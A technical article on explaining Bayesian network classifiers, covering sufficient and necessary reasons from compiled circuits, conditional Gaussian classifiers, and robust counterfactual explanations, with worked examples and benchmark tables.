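| | Blood pressure high and scan positive | Blood pressure high and scan positive |
| Necessary reasons | Blood pressure high | Blood pressure low or high |
| | Heart rate normal or scan positive | Heart rate normal or high, or scan positive |

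Violating a general necessary reason always changes the decision, as long as the other features stay the same. Ji and Darwiche show the difference with another invented patient, who is overweight and has blood type A. There are six ways to change both her weight category and her blood type, and only some of them reverse the decision. The general version of the reason rules out the ones that don't, leaving two that do.

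A program can obtain either kind of reason directly from the circuit. For the general reason, it deletes every condition that the patient doesn't meet. For the complete reason, it also narrows each remaining condition to the patient's value. Both take time proportional to the size of the circuit. Listing all the sufficient or necessary reasons can take much longer, because there may be very many of them.

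### Why not disease 0?

With three classes, "Why type 2?" and "Why not type 0?" are different questions. To answer the second, Zhang and Darwiche combine types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and look for its general necessary reasons. There are three, and each gives a smallest set of changes that would move this patient to type 0:

| Change to the patient's results | New diagnosis |
|---|---|
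| Scan negative and heart rate low | Type 0 |
| Heart rate low and blood pressure low or normal | Type 0 |
| Blood pressure normal and scan negative | Type 0 |
| Blood pressure normal | Type 1 |

The last row follows from combining the two sets of reasons. Normal blood pressure alone rules out type 2, but the patient still meets all three conditions for "not type 0", so only type 1 is left. No single change leads to type 0. The answer to "Why type 2?" would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how close the patient was to type 0, because it suggests that one different reading is enough.

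### The 554 problems

Zhang and Darwiche tested their algorithm on 554 classification problems from five existing networks, with a four-hour limit for each. It solved 492, while the 2019 algorithm solved 166. The new program was written in Python and the old one in Java, which usually runs faster, so the choice of language is unlikely to explain the improvement.

They also compared the two on four harder problems from Andes, a network with 223 variables, using all 22 of its possible features:

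| Class variable | New time (seconds) | Earlier time (seconds) | Speed-up | New size (nodes) | Earlier size (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 12 | 11,708 | 976 times | 5 | 47 |
| CNBG | 30 | 24,374 | 812 times | 2,453 | 2,893 |
| VKE | 262 | 27,495 | 105 times | 1,725 | 2,107 |
| MDA | 1,936 | 26,614 | 14 times | 2,894 | 5,454 |

TK has the largest speed-up, but it is also the simplest classifier. Its five-node circuit can depend on at most five features, so at least 17 of the 22 never affect the decision. Even the smallest speed-up, on MDA, cut the time from more than seven hours to about half an hour.

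The number of features remains the main obstacle. Two of the five networks have 60 and 117 variables that could serve as features, but the tests used no more than 30 at a time. Even so, 62 of the 554 problems were unsolved after four hours. In the worst case, the early test never succeeds and the program has to examine every combination, so the time grows exponentially. The benchmark also included only two-class problems, because the earlier algorithm can't handle more. The evidence that the method works for more than two classes consists of a proof and the 18-patient example, with no tests on large networks.

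### What people can do with thousands of nodes

The circuit for CNBG uses 2,453 nodes to describe 1,719,892 of the 4,194,304 possible cases. That is a large reduction, but nobody could understand the classifier by reading the circuit. The original network is easier to understand in one respect, since its arrows show which variables depend on which, but Chubarian and Turán point out that the arrows don't make it easy to see which inputs lead to which decisions.

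A person can trace a single case through an ordered decision diagram by hand. With 22 features, this takes at most 22 steps, however many nodes the diagram has. The new circuits have no such path, and working out a decision by hand could involve most of the nodes. In practice, people have to use software to query them.

The software can answer questions about all possible cases, such as whether a classifier is biased. Testing on examples can't settle these questions for a large classifier. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses decision diagrams to verify how classifiers behave. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits students who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four other conditions, one of which is coming from a rich hometown. One admitted student passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. The decision about her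 isn't biased, because she would have been admitted from any hometown. But one sufficient reason for the decision is the exam together with the hometown, and the exam alone isn't enough. Her explanation therefore proves that the classifier is biased, because the hometown must make the difference for some other applicant.

Such a proof applies to the original classifier only if the program compiled it correctly. For the Andes problems, an auditor could check this by running the network and the circuit on all 4.2 million inputs and comparing the answers. With 60 features, there would be too many inputs to compare, so the auditor would have to trust the compiler or check its code.

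Explanations of single decisions can also be too long. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), a tutorial by Darwiche, acknowledges that complete reasons can be too complex for people to interpret. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (2026) makes the same criticism of logic-based explanations generally and proposes a probabilistic version of sufficient reasons. As with naive Bayes, a shorter reason of this kind has a weaker guarantee. The difficulty extends beyond Bayesian networks, since *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) derives the same kinds of reasons from circuits for random forests.

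The formula also leaves out the probabilities. In Shih's network, the case with a 52% probability of "yes" satisfies the formula, and so does the case with all four features, which has a probability of 67%. Changing the quality of the evidence can also leave the formula the same, as changing the prior did in the admissions example. Chan and Darwiche describe a naive Bayes classifier that combines three pregnancy tests and reports a pregnancy if its probability is at least 90%. Improving the urine test so that it misses 10% of pregnancies instead of 27%, and roughly halving its false positives, doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. To find out how certain a diagnosis is, a doctor has to go back to the network.

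Before compilation, each feature must have a limited set of possible values. Someone has to divide blood pressure into low, normal and high, for example, and the formula then treats a reading just above the upper cut-off the same as one far above it. A patient can learn from the formula that normal blood pressure would change the diagnosis, but the cut-off is the only indication of how far the reading would have to fall. Different cut-offs could also produce different reasons for the diagnosis.

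## Conditional Gaussian classifiers for continuous features that depend on one another

A conditional Gaussian classifier keeps blood pressure as a number, so nobody has to divide it into low, normal and high. Within each class, it gives every feature a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean is a linear function of the feature's parents:

xᵢ ~ N(bᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ, σᵢ²)

The sum runs over the parents of xᵢ. Each class has its own constant bᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and variance σᵢ². If age is a parent of blood pressure with a weight of 0.5, each extra year raises the expected reading by half a unit. Within a class, the variance doesn't depend on the parents, so the model assumes that readings are as scattered among 30-year-olds as among 80-year-olds. Fitting the model takes one linear regression per feature in each class.

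### From regressions to log-odds

Each regression involves only one feature and its parents, but together they determine how every pair of features varies within a class. Liao and colleagues collect a class's weights in a matrix W, with wᵢⱼ in row i and column j and zeros where there is no arrow. If I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances, the covariance matrix of the class is

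S = (I − W)⁻¹ D [(I − W)⁻¹]ᵀ

The inverse accounts for influence that passes along chains of arrows. It equals I + W + W² + …, where W² covers chains of two arrows, W³ covers chains of three, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no cycles. If age affects weight and weight affects blood pressure, then age and blood pressure are correlated even without an arrow between them.

To classify a case, the program compares how well each class predicts each feature. Let mᵢ(0) and mᵢ(1) be the means that the two classes give feature i once its parents' values are known, and let σᵢ(0) and σᵢ(1) be the standard deviations. The feature then contributes

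tᵢ = log [σᵢ(0) / σᵢ(1)] + [xᵢ − mᵢ(0)]² / 2σᵢ(0)² − [xᵢ − mᵢ(1)]² / 2σᵢ(1)²

and the log-odds of class 1 are log [P(1) / P(0)] plus the sum of these terms. A term is positive if the feature's value, given its parents, is more probable in class 1 than in class 0. There is one term per feature, as in naive Bayes, but a term now depends on the parents' values as well.

The log-odds are quadratic because each term contains squares. Expanding the squares gives squares of single features, products of a feature with each of its parents, and products of two parents of the same feature. If both classes have the same weights and variances, these cancel and the log-odds are linear.

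### Two features that share their evidence

Suppose two classes are equally common and the network has an arrow from feature X1 to feature X2. X1 has mean 0 in class 0 and mean 1 in class 1, with variance 1 in both. Given X1, X2 has mean 0.8·X1 and variance 0.36 in both classes.

The regression for X2 is the same in both classes, so its term is always zero. The log-odds of class 1 are simply

x1 − 0.5

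Naive Bayes leaves out the arrow and looks at X2 on its own. X2 has variance 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in class 0 and mean 0.8 in class 1. This adds 0.8·x2 − 0.32 to the log-odds, for a total of

x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.82

For a case with x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1.0, the two classifiers disagree:

| | With the arrow | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Term for X1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Term for X2 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
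| Log-odds of class 1 | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| Probability of class 1 | 45% | 57% |
| Decision | Class 0 | Class 1 |

The class affects X2 only through X1, so once X1 is known, X2 adds no evidence about the class. Given x1 = 0.3, the expected value of X2 is 0.24 in both classes, and x2 = 1.0 is equally likely in both. Naive Bayes still treats x2 = 1.0 as evidence for class 1, because 1.0 is closer to that class's mean of 0.8 than to the other class's mean of 0. It therefore counts the evidence from X1 twice, once directly and once through X2.

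The mistake barely affects accuracy. The classifier with the arrow misclassifies 30.9% of all cases, and naive Bayes misclassifies 31.6%. But an explanation from naive Bayes would give X2 almost as much weight as X1, even though X2 adds no information about the class once X1 is known. The classifier with the arrow gives X2 a contribution of zero, though this depends on the arrow's direction. Reversing the arrow would leave the log-odds unchanged but divide them differently between the features.

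Now suppose that the slope in class 1 is −0.8 instead of 0.8. The squares still cancel but a product remains, and the log-odds become

x1 − 0.5 − 4.44·x1·x2

Raising X2 now favours class 0 if X1 is positive and class 1 if X1 is negative, so no single weight can describe its effect. The graph of this function is a saddle, which curves up in one direction and down in another. Liao and colleagues point out that the log-odds of these classifiers typically have this mixed curvature.

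*Bayesian classifiers based on kernel density estimation* (Pérez, Larrañaga and Inza, 2009) simulated a similar case, in which two features had a correlation of 0.75 in one class and −0.75 in the other. A Gaussian TAN reached the lowest possible error with 320 training cases. A TAN that first divided the features into intervals did only a little better than naive Bayes, however much data it had. The program chose the cut-offs for each feature separately, which lost much of the information about how the two features vary together.

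### Eleven data sets and one joint node

*Supervised classification with conditional Gaussian networks* (Pérez, Larrañaga and Inza, 2006) reports the main early test of these classifiers. The test used ten-fold cross-validation on eleven public data sets with only continuous features. This method divides each data set into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

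To build a TAN, the program needs to know how much information two features share within a class. For normal features this depends only on their correlation ρ in each class:

I(Xi; Xj | C) = −½ Σ P(c) log(1 − ρ²)

where the sum is over the classes. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51, and a correlation of 0.4 gives only 0.09.

Pérez and colleagues also tried joint nodes, which treat several features as a single variable with a multivariate normal distribution, so each feature in a node can depend on all the others. One of their methods starts with every feature in one joint node and drops features one at a time as long as the estimated accuracy improves. The table gives the accuracy of five of their classifiers and of linear discriminant analysis, a classic method that fits a multivariate normal distribution to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

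| Classifier | Vehicle data | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 47.3% | 77.0% |
| TAN, arrows chosen by shared information | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Any number of parents, arrows chosen by accuracy | 74.1% | 81.6% |
| Several joint nodes, found by merging features | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| One joint node | 90.7% | 84.0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 79.8% | 80.5% |

The vehicle data contain measurements of 846 silhouettes, and the task is to recognise which of four kinds of vehicle each shows. This data set accounts for more than half of the average gain from naive Bayes to a single joint node. On several others, such as the iris and wine data, every classifier was already close to the maximum. No other method in the comparison did significantly better than the single joint node on any data set.

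The classifier that allowed any number of parents did worse than TAN on the vehicle data, although it can represent any TAN. Its search added one feature or arrow at a time and stopped when no single addition helped. The means may also be wrong, because the paper's formula computes each parent's weight as if that parent were the only one, which is correct for several parents only if they are uncorrelated within the class.

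The most accurate classifier has the least informative graph. A joint node is equivalent to a network with every possible arrow, so readers can't use missing arrows to see which features are independent. Pérez and colleagues point out that it amounts to quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a separate multivariate normal to each class, applied to the selected features. Statisticians used that method long before anyone proposed conditional Gaussian networks as transparent models. Its predictions are as easy to recompute as a TAN's, but the features can go in any order, and each order divides the same log-odds differently among them.

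The size of the last improvement, from TAN to the joint node, is uncertain. In the 2009 experiments on the same vehicle data, Gaussian naive Bayes had an error of 54.3% and Gaussian TAN 23.3%, close to the earlier results. But quadratic discriminant analysis had an error of 40.2%, compared with 9.3% for the joint node in 2006. Dropping features could explain part of the difference, since near-duplicate features make a covariance matrix hard to invert accurately. A search guided by accuracy can also make the error look too low if the same cases are used to choose the features and test the classifier.

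Pérez and colleagues got a more cautious estimate in another 2006 experiment, where they trained on only a third of the vehicle data. The error was 54.5% for naive Bayes, 24.7% for TAN and 18.1% for one joint node. The joint node still had the lowest error of all the classifiers, but its lead over TAN was about half as large. Most of the improvement over naive Bayes came from giving each feature one additional parent.

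### How many numbers, and how much data

For each class, the model needs a constant and a variance for every feature and a weight for every arrow. With n features and every possible arrow, this comes to n(n + 3)/2 numbers, or 209 for the 19 features that Pérez and colleagues list for the vehicle data. Dividing each feature into three intervals instead would require more than a billion probabilities per class for a network with every arrow.

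But 209 is still a lot for this data set, which has about 212 vehicles per class. The wine data set is even smaller, with 179 wines in three classes and 13 features. When Pérez and colleagues trained on a third of the wines, about 20 per class, naive Bayes had an error of 1.4%, while the classifier with all features in one joint node had an error of 9.0%. A covariance matrix for 13 features has 91 separate entries, and 20 wines are too few to estimate them well.

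Bellón, Cerquides and Grosse (2013), in *Bayesian Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers with Applications to Mass Spectra Classification*, address this problem by averaging predictions over all plausible parameter values, weighted by how well the data support them. On standard data sets, this made the probabilities more accurate and left the error rate about the same. The probabilities also improved when they diagnosed early ovarian cancer from mass spectra, where there are many features and few patients. More accurate probabilities matter for explanations that report them, because a classifier fitted to few cases can pick the right class and still be far too confident.

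Conditional Gaussian networks can also include discrete features, but a discrete variable can't have a continuous parent. With this restriction, once the discrete values are known, all the continuous features together follow a multivariate normal distribution, which keeps the calculations exact. However, if doctors prescribe a drug because a patient's blood pressure is high, the modeller can't draw an arrow from blood pressure to the drug, and has to leave it out or point it the wrong way.

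The class is discrete too, so it can't have a continuous parent even when a continuous feature is one of its causes. Years of high blood pressure can cause heart disease, but in the graph the arrow has to run from the disease to the blood pressure. Liao and colleagues use only continuous features and removed two yes-or-no features from one of their data sets.

### Features that are not normal

Real features are often skewed or have several peaks. Of the eleven data sets from 2006, only one and part of another clearly fit the assumption of normal distributions, yet the classifiers did well on many of them. A classifier can assume the wrong distribution and still put the boundary between the classes in roughly the right place.

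It can also fail badly. One of the 2009 simulations has a single feature. Class 0 has half its values around 0 and half around 6, while class 1 has half around 3 and half around 9, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. Choosing the class with the nearest centre misclassifies 10% of cases. A Gaussian classifier with unlimited data would fit equally wide bell curves to the two classes, centred on 3 for class 0 and 6 for class 1. It would put the boundary at 4.5 and misclassify 47% of cases.

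An explanation based on this classifier would be that higher values favour class 1. This is true of the model but doesn't fit the data, where raising a value from 3 to 6 moves a case from the middle of a class 1 cluster to the middle of a class 0 cluster.

Kernel density estimation avoids the assumption by placing a small bell curve on every training case and averaging them. In the 2009 experiments, Pérez and colleagues tested classifiers of this kind on 21 data sets. The average error fell from 22.7% to 18.9% for naive Bayes and from 18.7% to 16.0% for TAN, while a small neural network averaged 14.9%. On a vowel recognition task, TAN's error fell from 22.7% to 10.6%, but on the vehicle data it rose from 23.3% to 31.1%.

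Adding arrows to the kernel classifiers made them slightly worse on average, with an error of 17.5% when every arrow was present. Kernel estimates need much more data as the number of variables grows. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many cases for a model with a fixed form, if that form is correct, but nearly five times as many for a kernel estimate of five variables together, such as a feature and four parents.

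Kernels also make explanations harder to check. Each feature still contributes one term to the log-odds, but computing that term requires the training cases, whereas computing it in the Gaussian model takes only a few numbers.

To build a semiparametric network, a program checks whether a linear Gaussian regression is good enough for each feature, and uses a more flexible estimate if not. The choice is useful because it shows which features the simpler description fits. Scutari (2022), in *Comments on: "Hybrid Semiparametric Bayesian Networks"*, found the accuracy of one such method encouraging, but warned that more flexibility can lead to overfitting, instability and difficulties with tuning.

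The width of the small bell curves can be tuned. *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) notes that the usual quick rule for choosing it can smooth away real detail. This may matter less for classification than for describing the data. In the 2009 experiments, the best possible width would have lowered the error by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but by about nine on one set of images.

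In the newest method, Alejandre, Larrañaga and Bielza (2026, *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*) replace the kernels with clusters of similar training cases. They fit one curve to each cluster, and the data determine the number of clusters. They tested three versions in 60 simulated settings with 200 to 100,000 training cases, giving every method the correct graph. In 59 settings, one of the three versions estimated the probabilities most accurately. Prediction was about 100 to 1,000 times faster than with the alternatives, though training was slower.

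A reader could inspect a few clusters much more easily than 100,000 small bell curves. But Alejandre and colleagues measured how well the networks described the data and did not test them as classifiers. Friedman and colleagues found, with less restricted networks, that a better description of the data doesn't always lead to better classification. The log-odds are also no longer quadratic, because the probability of each feature is now a ratio of two sums of curves.

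### Checking a sufficient reason

To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a conditional Gaussian classifier's decision, a program fixes those features, sets lower and upper bounds on the others, and finds the lowest log-odds of the predicted class within those bounds. If the lowest log-odds are above zero, the set guarantees the decision.

In the first two-feature example, the classifier with the arrow assigns the case (0.3, 1.0) to class 0, and x1 = 0.3 is a sufficient reason on its own, because X2 has no effect. Naive Bayes assigns the same case to class 1. If each feature can range from −3 to 3, neither value alone is enough for naive Bayes, so its sufficient reason contains both values, and each reason is correct for its own classifier.

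The sorting method for naive Bayes still works with normally distributed features. Each term depends on a single feature, so the program can find the largest loss for each one separately. It must also check values between the feature's bounds. Suppose that a feature has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. Values near −3 and 3 favour class 1, but values near 0 favour class 0. If the bounds were −3 and 3, a program that checked only those two values would wrongly treat the feature as always favouring class 1.

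When arrows connect the features, the worst value of one feature can depend on the value of another, so the program has to minimise over all the free features together. This problem is NP-hard in general for a quadratic with mixed curvature. Restricting it to Gaussian classifiers doesn't make it easier, because any quadratic function can be the log-odds of some pair of normal distributions.

Finding a reason also takes more than one check. The program can start with every feature fixed and free features one at a time, fixing one again if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it. For the vehicle data, this would take 19 checks, each needing three minimisations, one for each of the other classes.

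Liao and colleagues solve similar problems when searching for counterfactuals, but over a small region around a single point. With eight features, a general-purpose solver working directly on the quadratic usually finished the whole search in well under a second. With 32 features and arrows among them, one or two of every 25 runs had not finished after an hour. A sufficient reason requires proof that no lower value exists anywhere in a much larger region.

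Separate bounds for each feature also allow combinations that almost never occur. In the first two-feature example, the expected X2 for someone with x1 = 3 is about 2.4, but the bounds allow −3, which is nine standard deviations lower. An explanation may have to include extra features to rule out cases like this.

A program could instead let the free features range over an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that follows the correlations in the data. Efficient standard methods exist for minimising a quadratic over an ellipsoid, even when the quadratic curves upward in some directions and downward in others. The reasons would often be shorter and the checks faster, but the guarantee would no longer cover people whose values lie outside the ellipsoid.

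## Counterfactual explanations from a conditional Gaussian classifier

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would be enough to reverse a decision, whereas a sufficient reason gives a rejected applicant little advice about what to change. In February 2026, Liao and colleagues published a method for finding counterfactuals in a two-class conditional Gaussian classifier. The method includes a margin so that the decision still changes if the person follows the advice slightly imprecisely.

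### The nearest point with the other label

Suppose the classifier puts a person in class 0 and the person wants to be in class 1. The method searches for the point x closest to the person's actual values that satisfies

H(x) ≥ log [τ / (1 − τ)]

where H(x) is the log-odds of class 1 and τ is the probability of class 1 that the user requires. Liao and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which makes the right-hand side zero.

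Which point is closest depends on how the program measures distance. Ordinary distance counts a change of one year the same as a change of one dollar, and it ignores correlations. The remedy is whitening, which converts the features into new coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within class 0. If S₀ is the covariance matrix of class 0, the straight-line distance in these coordinates (the 2-norm) is

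d(x, x′) = √[(x − x′)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (x − x′)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a change that follows the correlations in class 0 is shorter than an equally large change that goes against them.

In the earlier two-feature classifier with log-odds of x1 − 0.5, both features have variance 1 in each class, and their correlation is 0.8. A person at (0, 0) has a 38% probability of class 1 and needs x1 to reach 0.5 for that probability to reach 50%. The nearest point with x1 = 0.5 is (0.5, 0) by ordinary distance and (0.5, 0.4) by whitened distance. The whitened distance is smallest at x2 = 0.4 because that is the model's expected value of X2 when X1 is 0.5. It is 0.50 to this point, compared with 0.83 to (0.5, 0).

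Raising X1 alone would change the decision, so (0.5, 0.4) is not two separate pieces of advice. If X1 causes X2, a person who raises X1 can expect X2 to change without further effort. If it doesn't, the recommended change achieves nothing. The method can't distinguish these cases because its arrows need not be causal.

Liao and colleagues use the covariance of class 0 because the person starts in that class and, in their view, still follows its distribution whatever label the new values receive. Oddly, this means the distance between two people can depend on which of them needs the explanation.

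Whitening does not require a Bayesian network. One can estimate a covariance matrix from data and use it to explain a neural network, and Liao and colleagues mention earlier counterfactual methods that used Mahalanobis distances. The graph helps by reducing the number of parameters to estimate. Whitening discourages unusual combinations of features without ruling them out. If more education without more age were the shortest way across the boundary, the search would still return it. The formulation also allows the search to recommend a lower age. The diabetes data in the experiments include age and number of pregnancies, neither of which a patient can reduce.

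### A margin for mistakes

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so falling slightly short of it leaves the decision unchanged. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, found that counterfactuals are often fragile in this way. After a setback, the person may need a much larger change than the explanation suggested, or may no longer be able to reach the goal.

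The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of robustness: to changes in the model, to the choice between competing models, to noisy execution of the advice, and to changes in the input. Liao and colleagues deal only with noisy execution. They require every point within a whitened distance γ of the counterfactual to be in class 1 as well, and call γ the robustness budget.

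With γ = 0.05 and the 2-norm, the worst slip in the two-feature example is (−0.05, −0.04), which runs back along the correlation. For the counterfactual, x1 must therefore be at least 0.55, and the nearest such point is (0.55, 0.44). When the log-odds are linear, as here, a program can calculate the margin in one step. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, give the formula, which raises the threshold by the budget γ times a measure of the size of the weights, here 0.05 × 1.

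A budget of 0.05 is small. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 units in class 0 and is uncorrelated with the other features, the budget covers errors of up to half a unit, which is less than an ordinary cuff can measure reliably. Maragno and colleagues also show how to choose a budget when the errors are independent and normally distributed. With eight features and a separate limit on each coordinate, a budget of 0.05 covers 95% of errors only if their standard deviation is below about 0.018. For blood pressure, that is less than a fifth of a unit. Liao and colleagues tested budgets of 0.01 and 0.05 but none larger.

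The margin doesn't guarantee protection against retraining either. Suppose a linear classifier accepts anyone with x2 ≥ 1. With ordinary distance and a budget of 0.05, a person at (10, 0) gets the counterfactual (10, 1.05). If retraining changes the rule slightly, to x2 − 0.01·x1 ≥ 1, that counterfactual scores 0.95 and the new rule rejects it. This example adapts one from Maragno and colleagues. Their version places the person too close to zero for it to work, but they are right that neither kind of robustness guarantees the other.

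### A search that argues with itself

The budget allows infinitely many slips, so no program can check them one by one. Liao and colleagues use a procedure from *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) that alternates between two smaller problems. The master problem is to find the nearest point that stays in class 1 under every slip on a finite list. The adversarial problem is to find the slip within the budget that lowers that point's log-odds the most. If the log-odds then fall short of the threshold by more than a tolerance ε, which Liao and colleagues set at 0.001, the program adds the slip to the list and repeats.

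In the two-feature example, the search runs as follows:

1. The list contains only "no slip", and the master problem returns (0.5, 0.4).
2. The adversarial problem finds the slip (−0.05, −0.04), which leaves the log-odds 0.05 too low. The program adds it to the list.
3. The master problem returns (0.55, 0.44).
4. The worst slip now brings the log-odds exactly to zero, so the program stops.

A theorem guarantees that this loop ends if the search region is bounded and the log-odds never change by more than G per unit of distance. Quadratic log-odds get steeper without limit, so they meet the second condition only if the region is bounded.

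The proof compares two candidates from different rounds. The slip that defeated the earlier one brought its log-odds more than ε below the threshold, while the later one has to withstand the same slip. The two candidates must therefore be more than ε/G apart, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many points with that spacing. For n features and a region of radius R, Liao and colleagues give the limit on the number of rounds as

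T ≤ (RG / ε)ⁿ

Mutapcic and Boyd have RG/ε + 1 inside the brackets, while a strict version of the packing argument gives 2RG/ε + 1. The difference hardly matters, because the bound is far too large to predict a running time. In the two-feature example, where G is 1, the formula with R = 3 gives a bound of nine million rounds, but the search takes two. With eight features and the same values, the bound is about 7 × 10²⁷. Mutapcic and Boyd say that the usual number of rounds is "vastly smaller".

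The theorem also requires the adversary to find the true worst slip every time. If it misses one, it underestimates the danger, and the program may stop too early. Maragno and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing their exact search with an earlier gradient-based search on neural networks. They asked for a margin of 0.2 in ten cases from each data set. The gradient-based search achieved it in none of the banknote or diabetes cases, while the exact search achieved it in all ten banknote cases and eight of the diabetes cases.

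### Replacing products with straight lines

Both problems are hard because the log-odds have mixed curvature. Liao and colleagues try giving the quadratic problem directly to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They also try first converting it into a mixed-integer linear program, which has only linear constraints but some yes-or-no variables.

The conversion uses McCormick relaxation. The program replaces each product x·y with a new variable z and keeps z near the product with four linear inequalities. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, these are

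z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x, z ≤ y

At x = 0.525 and y = 0.5, the true product is 0.2625, but z can be anything from 0.025 to 0.5. To tighten these bounds, the program divides each feature's range into pieces and applies separate inequalities in each. With 20 pieces for x, the number Liao and colleagues start with, z must lie between 0.25 and 0.275.

The remaining slack invalidates the theorem. The master problem can return a point that is in class 0, because inflated values of z make its log-odds look high enough. The adversary detects the failure and adds a slip to the list, but the same inflated values may let the point pass again. Candidates no longer have to be a minimum distance apart, so the counting argument fails.

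To make progress anyway, the program narrows the search around its latest solution, halving the width of every feature's range each round. If a feature runs from 0 to 10 and the first solution has it at 2, the second round searches only from 1 to 6, and can no longer find the best counterfactual if its value for that feature is 8. The initial range covers only the 5th to the 95th percentile of each feature, so the relaxed version never recommends a value outside those limits.

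The relaxed adversary's extra freedom in z can only overstate the worst slip, so a point that is safe against this adversary is also safe against the original one. The relaxation casts more doubt on whether the counterfactual is the nearest one than on whether it is robust.

### Three data sets

Liao and colleagues tested both approaches on public data about banknotes, diabetes and radar signals from the ionosphere. For each data set they compared naive Bayes, TAN and BAN, with 25 runs per setting and a limit of one hour per run. They learned the arrows from the data, which does not guarantee that the arrows are right. The table gives the average times for a budget of 0.05.

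| Data | Classifier | Arrows among features | Relaxed version (seconds) | Direct solution (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, 4 features | Naive Bayes | 0 | 0.27 | 0.010 |
| | TAN | 3 | 0.95 | 0.017 |
| | BAN | 5 | 1.6 | 0.028 |
| Diabetes, 8 features | Naive Bayes | 0 | 2.2 | 0.011 |
| | TAN | 7 | 64 | 0.022 |
| | BAN, at most two parents | 12 | 312 | 0.027 |
| | BAN | 18 | 872 | 0.073 |
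| Ionosphere, 32 features | Naive Bayes | 0 | Too large to run | 0.018 |
| | TAN | 31 | Too large to run | 4.0 |
| | BAN, at most two parents | 25 | Too large to run | 5.2 |

On the diabetes data, adding arrows made the relaxed version about 400 times slower, while the direct solution always averaged less than a tenth of a second. With a budget of 0.01, the relaxed version similarly slowed from 2.2 to 853 seconds. Using more pieces didn't help, because it reduced the number of rounds but made each one slower. In a comparison on the diabetes data, the two approaches found counterfactuals in similar places, so the extra time produced no visible improvement.

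The averages leave out runs that reached the one-hour limit. For the direct solution, this happened in 7 of the 100 ionosphere runs with arrows among the features. The TAN average of 4.0 seconds covers 23 runs, and counting the other two at an hour each would raise it to nearly five minutes. A typical user would get an answer in seconds, but an occasional user might get none. Liao and colleagues did not report results for a BAN without a limit on parents at this size.

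Many runs stopped with a remaining violation within the tolerance of 0.001. For these runs, Liao and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the promised radius within which every slip is safe. In the relaxed version, average coverage was 98% to 99% for a budget of 0.01 and above 99.6% for a budget of 0.05. In the direct version, it was always at least 99.8%.

For naive Bayes on the banknotes, the shortfall in the radius was about 0.00017 at both budgets, which is a smaller share of 0.05 than of 0.01. The higher percentages at the larger budget therefore don't mean that the method worked better there. The shortfall is easy to remove by requiring log-odds of 0.001 instead of zero, because a remaining violation of 0.001 then still leaves the person in class 1.

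### Which version comes with a guarantee

In the abstract, Liao and colleagues describe the relaxed version as "ensuring global optimality", meaning that no nearer robust counterfactual exists. But the body of the paper leaves neither version with a guarantee. There they say that the convergence guarantee "no longer holds" because of the relaxation, and that the direct solution "lacks global guarantees" and may get stuck in a local optimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

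The warning about the direct solution conflicts with the documentation of Gurobi, the solver Liao and colleagues used. According to Gurobi's manual page *Quadratic Constraints*, many other solvers find only local optima for problems of this kind, but Gurobi's algorithms search the entire solution space, maintain a valid bound on how good any solution could be, and reach a global optimum given enough time. In *Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP (bilinear terms + binaries)*, Liu asked on the company's support site whether a status of "optimal" certifies a global solution in such cases, and was told that it does, within the solver's tolerances. Gurobi has handled these problems by default since version 11, and Liao and colleagues used version 12.0.1.

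Gurobi also uses McCormick relaxations (Gurobi, 2020). It splits a variable's range in two, builds a tighter relaxation for each half, and discards a half only when it can prove that the half contains no better solution. The relaxed version of Liao, Yoo and colleagues' method discards parts of the range without such a proof. The simpler approach is therefore faster and better founded, provided that the search region is bounded and the run finishes.

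Liao and colleagues let the solver stop once it had proved that its answer was within 1% of the best possible, so a direct counterfactual can be about 1% farther away than necessary. The effect on robustness is smaller still, since a reported violation of 0.001 could actually be about 0.00101. Liao and colleagues interpret the timeouts on the ionosphere data as a sign of local optima, but a global solver that runs out of time may have found the best answer without yet proving that it is the best.

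### The order of the columns changes the answer

The experiments used the ∞-norm instead of the 2-norm, so the distance is the largest change in any whitened coordinate. This gives straight-sided regions, which the linear program needs. But many different sets of coordinates count as whitened, and the ∞-norm distance depends on which set is used, unlike the 2-norm distance.

Liao and colleagues obtain their coordinates from a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a matrix into a triangular matrix and its mirror image. They say that it keeps the distance aligned with the original features, and cite *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) in support. The same work warns that with this choice "we implicitly assume an ordering of the variables". *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) accordingly tests its two features in both orders. In the two-feature example, the choice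 of distance and order gives these counterfactuals for the person at (0, 0), without a margin:

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 2-norm | (0.5, 0) |
| Whitened 2-norm, either order | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Whitened ∞-norm, features listed as X1, X2 | (0.5, 0.36) |
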